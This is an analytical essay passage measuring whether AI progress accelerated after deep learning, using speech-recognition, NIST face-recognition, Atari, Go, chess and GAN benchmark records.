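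The test also had a flaw. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the Switchboard calls that everyone uses for training, so a network may have learned their voices. IBM thought this made the scores deceptively good. Stolcke and Droppo checked the four new speakers and found that Microsoft's recogniser had a higher error rate on them, 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But the human transcribers, who had not been trained on anyone's voice, also did worse on those four, at 7.7% against 6.0%. The new speakers were probably harder to understand. This is decent evidence that familiar voices did not have a large effect on the scores, but four speakers are too few to rule out a small one.

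### What kinds of mistakes

People and machines mostly got the same short words wrong, such as "I", "it" and "and". The clearest difference was that Microsoft's recogniser often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh". People rarely confuse the two, because "uh-huh" is used to tell the other person to carry on and "uh" to show that the speaker hasn't finished. On Switchboard the machine made this mistake 29 times and the human transcribers 4 times. Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine, and asked which was which. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

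In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Hannun (2017) objected that the word error rate treats all mistakes alike. Transcribing "let's meet up Tuesday" as "let's meet up today" changes the day of the meeting, while dropping "up" leaves the meaning intact, yet each counts as one error. In his experience, human transcribers make fewer mistakes that change the meaning. The conference experiment does not refute this, since people can fail to tell two transcripts apart even if one gets the meaning wrong slightly more often.

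He complained more broadly that the Switchboard recordings have mostly native speakers of American English, little background noise and a separate channel for each person, which keeps voices from overlapping. Results from Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed machines falling much further behind people as noise increased. The record-setting systems were also impractical because they combined many networks, which took a lot of computing power, and some of those networks could not start until the speaker had finished. eWeek's *Microsoft Researchers Set New Speech Recognition Record* (2017) listed noise, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved.

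The error rate on Switchboard did fall, but the claim of human parity covers only American strangers chatting on a clear telephone line. IBM's CallHome result suggests that in 2017 systems did not yet match humans even on calls between friends.

### After 2017

*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, May 2021) reported a record error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard. The record had fallen by 0.07 halvings a year since August 2017, a quarter of the pace of the previous two years. IBM described the result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". It also warned that the team had tuned the system's settings on the test recordings, and that the human error rate might be lower than the 5.1% IBM had measured.

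In 2016, a reader of the Language Log post had asked who wrote the perfect transcript against which professionals got 5.9% of words wrong. The reference transcript was not perfect, and for *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to recheck it against the audio. The linguist could consult four new human transcripts but no machine output, so the corrections could not simply copy the recognisers. Most of the corrections reversed the effects of an old script that had turned every contraction into two words, such as "I'm" into "I am", whatever the speaker had said.

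The corrected reference and some smaller scoring changes lowered the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.3% to 2.3%. Two commercial services that used human transcribers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, measured the same way. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because IBM's system received the calls already cut into separate utterances and the human transcribers did not.

Correcting the reference transcripts lowered the error rates of all six recognisers that Faria and colleagues tested by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points, though the best made less than half as many errors as the worst. Transcript errors therefore add about two points to a recogniser's measured error rate, largely regardless of its accuracy. Subtracting two points from each record error rate raises the pace of improvement to 0.42 halvings a year for 2015–2017 and 0.11 for 2017–2021, leaving the slowdown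 just as sharp.

IBM's results on other recordings, where there was more room to improve, give another check.

| Recordings | IBM, May 2015 | IBM, March 2017 | IBM, May 2021 | Halvings a year, 2015–2017 | Halvings a year, 2017–2021 | IBM's human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 5.1% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 14.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 6.8% |
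| 2002 evaluation | | 8.3% | 6.3% | | 0.10 | 6.0% |
| 2004 evaluation | | 7.7% | 5.2% | | 0.14 | 4.7% |

Progress on CallHome slowed much less than on Switchboard, and by 2021 the machine had caught up with IBM's careful transcriber there too. Some of the slowdown on Switchboard was therefore specific to that test. Still, progress on all four test sets was slower than 0.15 halvings a year after 2017.

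The acceleration in speech recognition faded. The record improved by an average of 0.09 halvings a year from 1995 to 2011, including the flat years, and by 0.07 after 2017, or 0.11 with the answer key corrected. The flat years alone would be a poor baseline, though using them would change the outcome to "settled". The verdict is also a little uncertain because IBM's 2021 record replaced its own earlier one. Other laboratories may have stopped trying, in which case the record slowed more than the technology did.

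The record does not show clearly how telephone transcription progressed after 2017, because researchers turned to general speech models. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from the web, while the IBM and Microsoft systems were trained on about 2,000 hours of mostly telephone speech. General models are meant to handle any recording, so their scores do not continue those of earlier systems specialised for one kind of call. When Faria and colleagues ran Amazon's, Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's commercial recognisers on the Switchboard test in early 2022, the best of them made about twice as many errors as IBM's research system, even with the corrected reference.

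## Face recognition in the United States government's tests, 1993 to today

The speed-up in face recognition, even more than the one in speech recognition, looks smaller when compared with a longer record. The US standards agency NIST has tested commercial face recognition software for more than two decades. The best program of 2013 failed about 4% of the time when searching for a person among 1.6 million. By 2018 the best program's failure rate was 0.2%, and the industry had switched to deep convolutional networks. Progress over those five years was six to ten times as fast as in the three slow years before 2013, but less than twice as fast as over the whole record since 1993.

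### How the tests work

Each company sends NIST compiled software, which NIST runs without seeing how it works. The software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers ranging in size from under 100 bytes to a few kilobytes. It then compares the templates of two photographs and returns a similarity score. The photographs come mostly from government files, such as police mugshots and visa applications. NIST withholds them from vendors, who therefore cannot train on them.

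The simpler task is verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph. The software accepts the match if the similarity score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold lets through more impostors (false matches), while raising it turns away more rightful owners (false non-matches). The right balance depends on the use. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), false matches in a hunt for a suspect can lead to false accusations, while too many misses make the software useless.

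A vendor can lower either error rate by letting the other rise, so NIST fixes the false match rate and reports the false non-match rate. Suppose a system scores 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person. NIST sets the threshold so that the system accepts one of the different-person pairs as a match. If 30 of the same-person pairs score below that threshold, the system has a false non-match rate of 3% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

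Searching a gallery is much harder. With 1.6 million people enrolled, a threshold that lets through one mismatched pair in 1,000 would return about 1,600 wrong people for every search. NIST therefore scores searches in two ways. For police investigations, where an examiner reviews the suggestions, NIST sets no threshold and usually measures how often the right person fails to come first on the list. For automatic use, NIST sets the threshold so that only one search in 1,000 for someone who isn't in the gallery returns any name. In a gallery of 1.6 million, that allows roughly one false match in 1.6 billion comparisons. The right person counts as found only if their score clears the threshold.

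### From 4% to 0.2%

In 2018 NIST repeated its 2013 search test exactly, with the same mugshots and the same gallery of 1.6 million people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compared the best software from the two years.

| Failure | October 2013 | June 2018 | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not first on the list | 4.1% | 0.23% | 0.89 |
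| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 0.92 |
| Right person missed, with false alarms in 1 search per 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 0.56 |

The Japanese company NEC had the best results in 2013. By 2018, at least 28 of the about 40 developers that entered had software that beat NEC's 2013 program. This gain was spread across most of the industry, whereas AlexNet had been a single entry far ahead of its rivals.

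The pace before 2013 is uncertain because NIST's publications give different failure rates for 2010. In its announcement of the results, NIST (2018) gave the failure rate as 5% in 2010, 4% in the report published in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. A fall from 5% to 4% between the 2010 and 2013 tests is 0.09 halvings a year, about a tenth of the later pace. But NIST's original report on the 2010 test, *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011), gave a miss rate of 8% on mugshots and 5% on visa photographs, which are easier to match because an official checks them. The 5% in the announcement may well be the visa figure, which would not be comparable with the 4%. Starting from 8%, the pace would be 0.28 halvings a year.

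It is fairer to compare only the four developers who entered both tests. NIST reported in 2014 that they had cut their errors by between 10% and almost 30%, which is 0.04 to 0.15 halvings a year. NEC, the record-holder, was at the top of that range. Progress from 2013 to 2018 was about six times as fast as NEC's earlier rate of about 0.15.

### A baseline of seventeen years

The US government's face recognition tests provide a longer baseline than three years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, started them in 1993. The early tests measured verification. The 2010 report compiled the miss rates of the best systems, all at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

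| Year | Photographs | Genuine pairs missed | Halvings a year since the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Laboratory portraits | 79% | |
| 1997 | Laboratory portraits | 54% | 0.14 |
| 2002 | Visa applications | 20% | 0.29 |
| 2006 | Visa applications | 2.6% | 0.74 |
| 2010 | Visa applications | 0.3% | 0.78 |

The error rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 0.3% in 2010, halving eight times, or once every 2.1 years. The 2010 report and *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, by Phillips, Grother and Micheals, both describe this as an improvement of roughly three orders of magnitude, but a factor of about 263 is nearer two and a half.

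The early figures in the series are hard to compare. The 1993 figure comes from a later rerun of an old method, eigenfaces, which describes a face as a weighted mixture of standard face patterns. A person had to mark the eyes first, whereas the 1997 system was fully automatic. According to *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007), the first programs ran on only a few hundred images, and by 1997 the test used sets of 3,000. The photographs also changed between 1997 and 2002, though Grother, Quinn and Phillips argue that the two sets are about equally hard, since one baseline program scored similarly on both.

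The last three tests are the most reliable evidence because they used the same visa photographs. Errors fell by 0.76 halvings a year over eight years, before any vendor had a deep convolutional network. NIST also compared its 2002 test with similar experiments from 2000 and found that errors had halved in two years, or 0.5 halvings a year.

Here is the 2013–2018 pace for searches, 0.89 halvings a year, against each of these baselines:

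| Baseline | Task | Halvings a year | 2013–2018 was faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013, from NIST's 5% and 4% | Search | 0.09 | 9 to 10 times |
| 2010–2013, NEC alone | Search | 0.15 | 6 times |
| 1993–2010 | Verification | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| 2002–2010, same photographs | Verification | 0.76 | 1.2 times |

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the long record measures verification and the recent one measures search. Of the two search scores, the one with a fixed rate of false alarms is closer to the verification score, and on that score the 2013–2018 pace was 0.56, only a fifth faster than 1993–2010 and slower than 2002–2010. But a search through 1.6 million people at that setting is a far stricter test than verification, and strict tests leave more errors that no software can fix. Both comparisons are imperfect, and the true size of the acceleration probably lies between them.

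Measuring the slow and fast years of searching together also avoids the problem. The error fell from NIST's 5% in 2010 to 0.23% in 2018, or 0.55 halvings a year. NIST's own estimates of the total gain are larger. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence technology, quoted Patrick Grother, who co-wrote NIST's reports, as estimating "maybe a factor of 50 or 60", and a later NIST report gave two orders of magnitude. Those estimates would imply 0.7 to 0.8 halvings a year, about the same rate as for verification from 2002 to 2010.

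If the miss rate had kept falling from 5% in 2010 at the 1993–2010 pace, it would have been about 0.36% in June 2018. The actual rate was 0.23%, a little over a year ahead of that pace. At the faster 2002–2010 pace, it would have been 0.07%, so by that measure the industry was well behind. Deep networks may therefore have done little more than end a slow period, much as they did in speech recognition.

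After the 2006 test, the Live Science article *Feds* reported that face recognition had improved by a factor of 20 in five years, with false rejections falling from 20% to 1%. The 1% seems to come from high-resolution laboratory photographs. On the visa photographs used in 2002, the gain was a factor of eight. In 2018, NIST again announced a twentyfold gain, this time measured on identical photographs, so the figure was better supported.

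### Why deep networks arrived late

In 2013, a year after AlexNet, the best face search software still used older methods. Part of the delay before the tests recorded deep learning's gains comes from the testing schedule. NIST ran its vendor tests every two to four years until 2017, when it began to accept verification software at any time, and its next large mugshot search test did not open until February 2018. The two search tests were four and a half years apart, so search accuracy could have improved steadily or in a single burst at any point between them.

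The task also differs from ImageNet's in that a face system has to handle people it has never seen, while an ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 categories it saw in training. The usual solution is to train a network to tell apart a large set of people, discard its last layer, and use the numbers from the layer before as the template. This works if the network has learned to ignore whatever changes between two photographs of the same person, such as lighting, expression and the angle of the head. To learn that, it needs many pictures of each of many people. According to Grother and colleagues' 2018 report, the first research used about 10,000 people, and later work used about ten million.

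Researchers also had a different goal. Their main benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, tests only whether a system can tell if two press photographs show the same person, and it allows many false matches. A network could do very well on it and still be useless for picking one person out of millions. Vendors with working products had to find out whether the new method remained accurate at strict thresholds, and some combined it with their existing software before replacing the old software entirely.

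By 2018 image recognition had advanced considerably. The designs of very deep networks and ResNets were freely available, and vendors could adopt them without repeating the steps that led to them. The 2013–2018 gain in face recognition therefore probably combines, in one interval, several years of progress made elsewhere in image recognition. That is my best reading of the timing, and NIST could not check it because vendors keep their methods secret.

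### What the best software still got wrong

Ageing is the largest remaining cause of error in long-running police files. To measure its effect, NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. Microsoft's software, the best on this test, failed to put the right person first in 0.32% of searches when the photographs were two years apart, and in 1.6% when they were 18 years apart. For a weaker product, from Rank One, the rate rose from 2.1% to 15.4%. Injuries cause many of the other misses, since a bruised or bandaged face can look very different from the one on file.

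Lookalikes matter little when an examiner reviews the list, but they are a serious problem for automatic searches. NIST added photographs of one twin to a gallery and searched for the other. The five programs it tested returned the wrong identical twin in at least 99% of cases, and they did no better with fraternal twins of the same sex. NIST estimates that a gallery of 12 million people contains hundreds of thousands of twins. Limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000 therefore requires a very high threshold, and many genuine matches with an old or poor photograph fall below it. In June 2018, the best program missed 10.7% of people in a gallery of 12 million at that setting, although the right person was usually first on the list.

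The low error rates also depend on a cooperative subject, decent light and someone behind the camera. In the 2002 test, the best systems recognised only half of the people photographed outdoors when 1% false matches were allowed. Webcam pictures were still clearly harder to match in 2018. Programs have made some progress on awkward poses. By late 2018, a few could match a side view to a frontal photograph almost as well as the best programs of 2010 matched two frontal ones.

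Error rates also differ between groups of people. NIST found in 2002 that men were easier to identify than women, and older people easier than younger ones. In the 2010 test men were again easier to identify, and five of six programs recognised Black people more readily than White people. Grother, Quinn and Phillips warned that the photographs might be the cause. For example, women are shorter on average, so a police camera at a fixed height photographs them at a worse angle. These results cover only missed matches. In December 2019 NIST published a separate report on how missed and false matches vary with age, sex and race.

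### After 2018

The 2018 report left open whether the "revolution" was continuing or had "moved into a more evolutionary phase". It leaned towards a continuing revolution, because some developers had cut their misses as much as fivefold between February and June of that year. Much of that improvement could have come from developers who were catching up, so it does not show that the best results improved as quickly.

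After a further round of submissions that autumn, NIST (2019) reported that the best program failed to put the right person first in 0.31% of searches of the 12-million gallery, down from 0.45% in June, and concluded that development "continues apace". Some of these misses occurred because a few photographs showed something other than a face, showed a face in profile, or carried the wrong person's name. With those photographs removed, the miss rate roughly halved over the same period, from 0.27% to 0.13%. Faulty photographs therefore accounted for more than half of the remaining 0.31% and hid much of the progress.

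Since then the rank-one score has had little room to improve. When the software could use every earlier photograph of a person, the best program missed in 0.14% of searches, or about 200 of 154,549. In February 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) still described the best rate as "approaching 0.1%", the same words as the year before.

Automatic searches had more room for improvement. In 2020, with false alarms in one search per 1,000, the two best programs missed between 4% and 7% of people in the 12-million gallery, compared with 10.7% in June 2018. But the 2020 gallery held all of each person's photographs, while the 2018 gallery held only the latest. NIST had found that the extra photographs alone can cut misses by up to half, so the software may have improved a lot or hardly at all.

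The test is still running under a slightly different name, and NIST has added photographs from visa counters, border crossings and kiosks, according to ID Tech Wire, a trade publication. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced top results in the search test. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company claimed over 40% fewer errors on visa searches than its own 2025 submission. That would be about 0.7 halvings in roughly a year, close to the pace of 2013–2018. But this compares one company with itself, and a company that was behind can improve much faster than the record does.

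The fast pace lasted at least until late 2018 and the software went on improving, but its pace after that can't be determined, because the mugshot test was by then close to its ceiling and the stricter test changed its gallery. Measured against the 2002–2010 baseline, there was hardly any acceleration.

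## Atari games and Go, 2013 to 2020 and after

Games suit AI research because a program can play millions of them and be judged by the results, without an answer key that might contain mistakes. Between 2013 and 2017, programs with deep networks overtook people on most Atari games and went from strong amateur level to well beyond the best professionals at Go. Go programs had been improving for decades, so their record can show whether the pace changed, but there are almost no Atari results from before 2013 for comparison.

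### Learning by playing

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward such as points in a game, and adjusts itself to collect more. This is difficult because a reward often arrives long after the action that earned it.

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, published its first Atari system in 2013 and a fuller version, the deep Q-network or DQN, in 2015. A convolutional network took in the pixels on the screen and estimated, for each joystick move, how many points the program could still expect to score. After every move, the training program compared the estimate with a target:

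target = points just scored + 0.99 × best estimate for the next screen

If a move scored 10 points and the network's estimate for the best follow-up was 50, the target was 59.5. Training moved the estimate for the first move towards the target, so better estimates for late moves gradually improved the estimates for earlier ones. DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games it tried, and on 29 of them DQN got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score.

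Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

(program's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

If random play earns 200 points, the human tester 1,200 and the program 700, the program scores 50%. Papers usually summarize results with the median score over 57 games.

### The Atari record

Miles Brundage, who studied trends in AI progress, wrote in his March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Atari programs had been near human level as recently as around 2014 and 2015. By the time of the essay, their median score was well above 100% of human level and their average was around 600%.

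Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to compare how many frames of play each system had needed to reach a given median score. This distinguished improvements in learning from the effect of more practice.

| Quantity | Pace |
|---|---|
| Best median score, any amount of play | doubled every 12 months |
| Best median score with 200 million frames per game | doubled every 23 months |
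| Frames per game in the most ambitious projects | doubled about every 7 months |
| Frames needed to match DQN's median score | halved every 11 months |

About half of the progress in scores therefore came from more practice, and the rest from better methods and more computation per frame. Two hundred million frames equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and the 90 billion that the largest project used by 2020 equal about 47 years. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) pointed out that no human record-holder could have played 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years, because Atari games were not yet that old.

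The experience programs needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score, but progress was uneven. Dorner found hardly any gain in 2016, then rapid gains in 2017 and 2018, after researchers began training networks to predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of the average. The 2018 record for matching DQN's score with the fewest frames still stood when he wrote. He also warned that the trend could not last, because if it did, programs would learn some tasks instantly within a decade.

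The median can also be high despite many failures, since a program can score zero on 28 of the 57 games and still have an excellent median. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) dealt with the hardest games and presented the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57. The program learned a range of playing styles, from mostly trying unfamiliar things to only collecting points, and a separate mechanism chose which style to practise at each stage of training.

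After a program had beaten people on every game, researchers could still try to reach that level with less play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reported a 200-fold cut in the experience needed. With one billion frames, its agent scored 3.5 times as much on Asteroids as Agent57 had with 90 billion, though only a third as much on Alien. Taken at face value, the 200-fold cut means the experience needed halved every four months, far faster than Dorner's trend. But Agent57's designers were not trying to reduce the experience needed. Dorner describes an older system whose efficiency with very little data improved more than tenfold when researchers simply retuned it for that purpose, so part of any such gain comes from a change of goal.

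We can't tell from the Atari results whether progress accelerated or what followed. The benchmark dates from 2013, so there is no earlier trend to compare the fast years with, and after 2020 whether a system matched human players no longer distinguished the best systems from one another.

### What an Elo rating means

On the Elo scale, if one player's rating is d points higher than another's, then

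chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In October 2015 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the European champion Fan Hui. DeepMind rated the program at 3,140 and Fan Hui at 2,908. With a 232-point advantage, AlphaGo would be expected to win 79% of games, and it won 8 of the 10 they played. This agreement is unsurprising because DeepMind used those ten games to estimate the ratings.

Each gain of 120 Elo points doubles the odds of beating a given opponent, whatever the starting level, so a steady yearly gain in points means the odds double at a steady rate. This makes Elo gains roughly comparable to halvings of an error rate.

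### Go before AlphaGo

A game-playing program usually searches a tree of possible moves and replies. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^124 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. Chess programs stop searching after some number of moves and judge the position with a formula, but nobody had found a good formula for Go.

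Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the problem. The program plays many games to the end from a position, choosing moves more or less at random, and uses the share it wins to estimate how good the position is. It then plays more of these trial games from the moves that have done best, so it searches the most promising lines of play more deeply.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles the record of Go programs. In a yearly challenge that ended in 2000, programs played strong young players with a head start of several free moves, called handicap stones. The head start the programs needed shrank by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three. From about 2007 to 2012, programs on the KGS online Go server gained about one dan a year. A dan is a grade of amateur strength,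 worth roughly one handicap stone or 230 Elo points. The new search method therefore did not obviously change the pace of progress, although the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo added two deep convolutional networks to Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind trained one of them, the policy network, to suggest moves, using 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server. It predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier programs. DeepMind then improved the network through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from who wins. The resulting version beat the one trained only on human games more than 80% of the time.

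The value network estimated who would win from a given position. Consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical, so a first version trained on whole games memorised their results. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each.

During a game, the search repeatedly walked down the tree. At each step it chose the move with the highest sum of two numbers:

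average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search favors moves with a high P early on, then tries them less often unless the results are good. At the end of each walk, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.

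AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in their formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### Method or hardware

Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, had suggested such a delay. Brundage disputed that AlphaGo was so far ahead of its time, mainly because it ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1,929, and the last column converts the lead of each AlphaGo version it tested over Crazy Stone into years at the earlier pace of 230 points a year.

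| AlphaGo version | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors, 1 graphics processor | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| 48 processors, 8 graphics processors | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| 1,202 processors, 176 graphics processors | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |

On the smallest machine, AlphaGo was only about a year ahead. The comparison slightly understates its lead, because DeepMind tested that version at two seconds a move and Crazy Stone at five. But Crazy Stone was no longer the strongest rival. Facebook's Go program had gained two to three dan in a few months. An experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, one above Crazy Stone, reportedly thanks to newly added neural networks.

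The older record has the same weakness. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which charts games against people, mixes programs that ran on two-core laptops in 2014 with the version of AlphaGo that ran on a cluster in 2015.

But hardware explained only part of the gap. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, and less at higher levels. Moving Crazy Stone from its 32 processors to AlphaGo's 1,202 would be about five doublings, which would account for at most about 520 of the 1,211 points. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on a single machine with parts removed. The program's rating was 1,457 with neither network, 2,416 with the policy network alone, and 2,890 with both. The networks added over 1,400 points, though they needed graphics processors to run, and the older programs would have had no use for those chips.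 Moving from 8 graphics processors to a cluster with 176 added only 250 points.

Brundage also objected that DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas one or two people or a university group had written most earlier programs. He added that some forecasts had been close. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best people in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, and the experts who expected a long wait made their forecasts after the slowdown. As with speech and faces, the leap looks much smaller against the longer trend than against the slow years just before it. Brundage still thought AlphaGo might have come a few years ahead of schedule.

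### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Whether AlphaGo was a single jump depends on the progress that followed. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated four versions of AlphaGo in one tournament, with five seconds per move, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

| Version | Date | Rating | Points a year since previous | Chips in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | 176 graphics processors |
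| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,430 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,340 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 440 | 4 TPUs |

Ratings rose by about 1,020 points a year over the two years, more than four times the earlier pace, while the number of chips used in play fell. If this had been only a one-time jump, growth should have returned to its earlier rate afterward, but it did not.

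Much of the later gain came from better networks. Residual networks, which had won the 2015 ImageNet contest, added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also learned without any human games. It started from random play and repeated a simple cycle:

1. The program plays itself, searching 1,600 lines of play before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
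2. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the ones the search settled on, and its forecast of the winner towards the actual winner.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are then stronger.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version in all 100 games they played. A network with the same design that learned from human games was better at predicting professional moves but lost to the self-taught one. The computing had largely shifted from playing to training. The final version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, and AlphaGo Zero is an outlier in compilations of training compute.

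These ratings come from DeepMind's own programs playing each other, which could exaggerate the differences, but they predict the results well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies an 87% chance of winning each game, and it won 89 of 100.

Between the last two AlphaGo versions that DeepMind rated, playing strength rose by 440 Elo points a year, well below the peak rate but nearly twice the rate of about 230 before AlphaGo. The evidence is thin, because those versions were only nine months apart and DeepMind rated no later version on the same scale. Google DeepMind (2017) noted that the Master version had by then beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, by AI Impacts, dates the first Go program to 1968 and the win over Ke Jie to May 2017. Computers thus took almost fifty years to reach the top of the human range, but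 only the last 19 months of that to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie.

### Chess, a longer series

Chess has the longest useful record of any game. Since the 1980s, the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Its best program gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, which Grace describes as fairly smooth. The pace did not change around May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a specially built machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match that many people took as a turning point for AI.

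In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The only notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress. That year a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association that compiled the ratings moved to faster computers, which alone raised ratings by about 120 points. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, so part of the gain came from software. The top rating in all three lists then hardly improved until at least 2012.

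*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applied the method of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Older chess programs relied on years of specialised human work, but AlphaZero needed only the rules. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) reports that it played Stockfish, a champion chess program, and had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Counting a draw as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of ordinary progress in computer chess. The post rates the achievements in Go and shogi as greater.

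Neural networks probably helped less in chess because chess programs already judged positions well, while Go programs had not. Chess programs also draw more of their games against each other as they approach perfect play, so even a much better program gains few rating points. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added their own small neural network to judge positions.

### After AlphaGo

DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after the match with Ke Jie, and by about 2020 the large laboratories were spending much more on language models than on games. Progress in Go continued as volunteers and small teams rebuilt the self-play method in open programs such as KataGo, which soon played far above human level. These programs' ratings use different scales from DeepMind's, so they cannot be added to its series.

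In 2022 and 2023 researchers trained a program purely to find weaknesses in KataGo. It beat KataGo in almost every game, often by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the strategy and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Elo ratings predict results against opponents like those a player has already met, so they are a poor guide to how it will do against a strategy no normal opponent would try.

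Games have since returned as tests, this time of language models. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's competition website, opened an arena where general-purpose models play games such as chess against each other. The models had not been built for chess and played it far worse than specialised programs, sometimes attempting illegal moves. Their results give some evidence about general reasoning, but they cannot be treated as a continuation of the progress made by Stockfish or AlphaZero.

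## Image generation by adversarial networks, 2014 to 2019, and the diffusion models that replaced them

Image generation has no error rate like the ones for labelling photographs or transcribing speech, because many different pictures of a dog can look right. Researchers instead compare systems with a statistical score. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) improved very quickly on that score in 2018 and 2019 and nearly stopped improving after 2020. In 2021 a different method, diffusion, set a new record and continued to improve on it, so the best score alone does not show most of the GANs' slowdown.

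### Two networks in competition

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator takes a picture, x, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph from the training collection. Both networks act on the same quantity:

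V = average of log D(x) over real photographs + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated pictures

Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it, which is why the objective is called minimax. V is close to 0 when the discriminator is always right. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, it outputs 0.5 for everything, and V is 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39.

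For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_real / (p_real + p_generated), where p_real and p_generated measure how common a given image is among the real and generated images. If a kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the discriminator outputs 0.75, and the generator can lower V by making more images of that kind. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V is lowest when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones.

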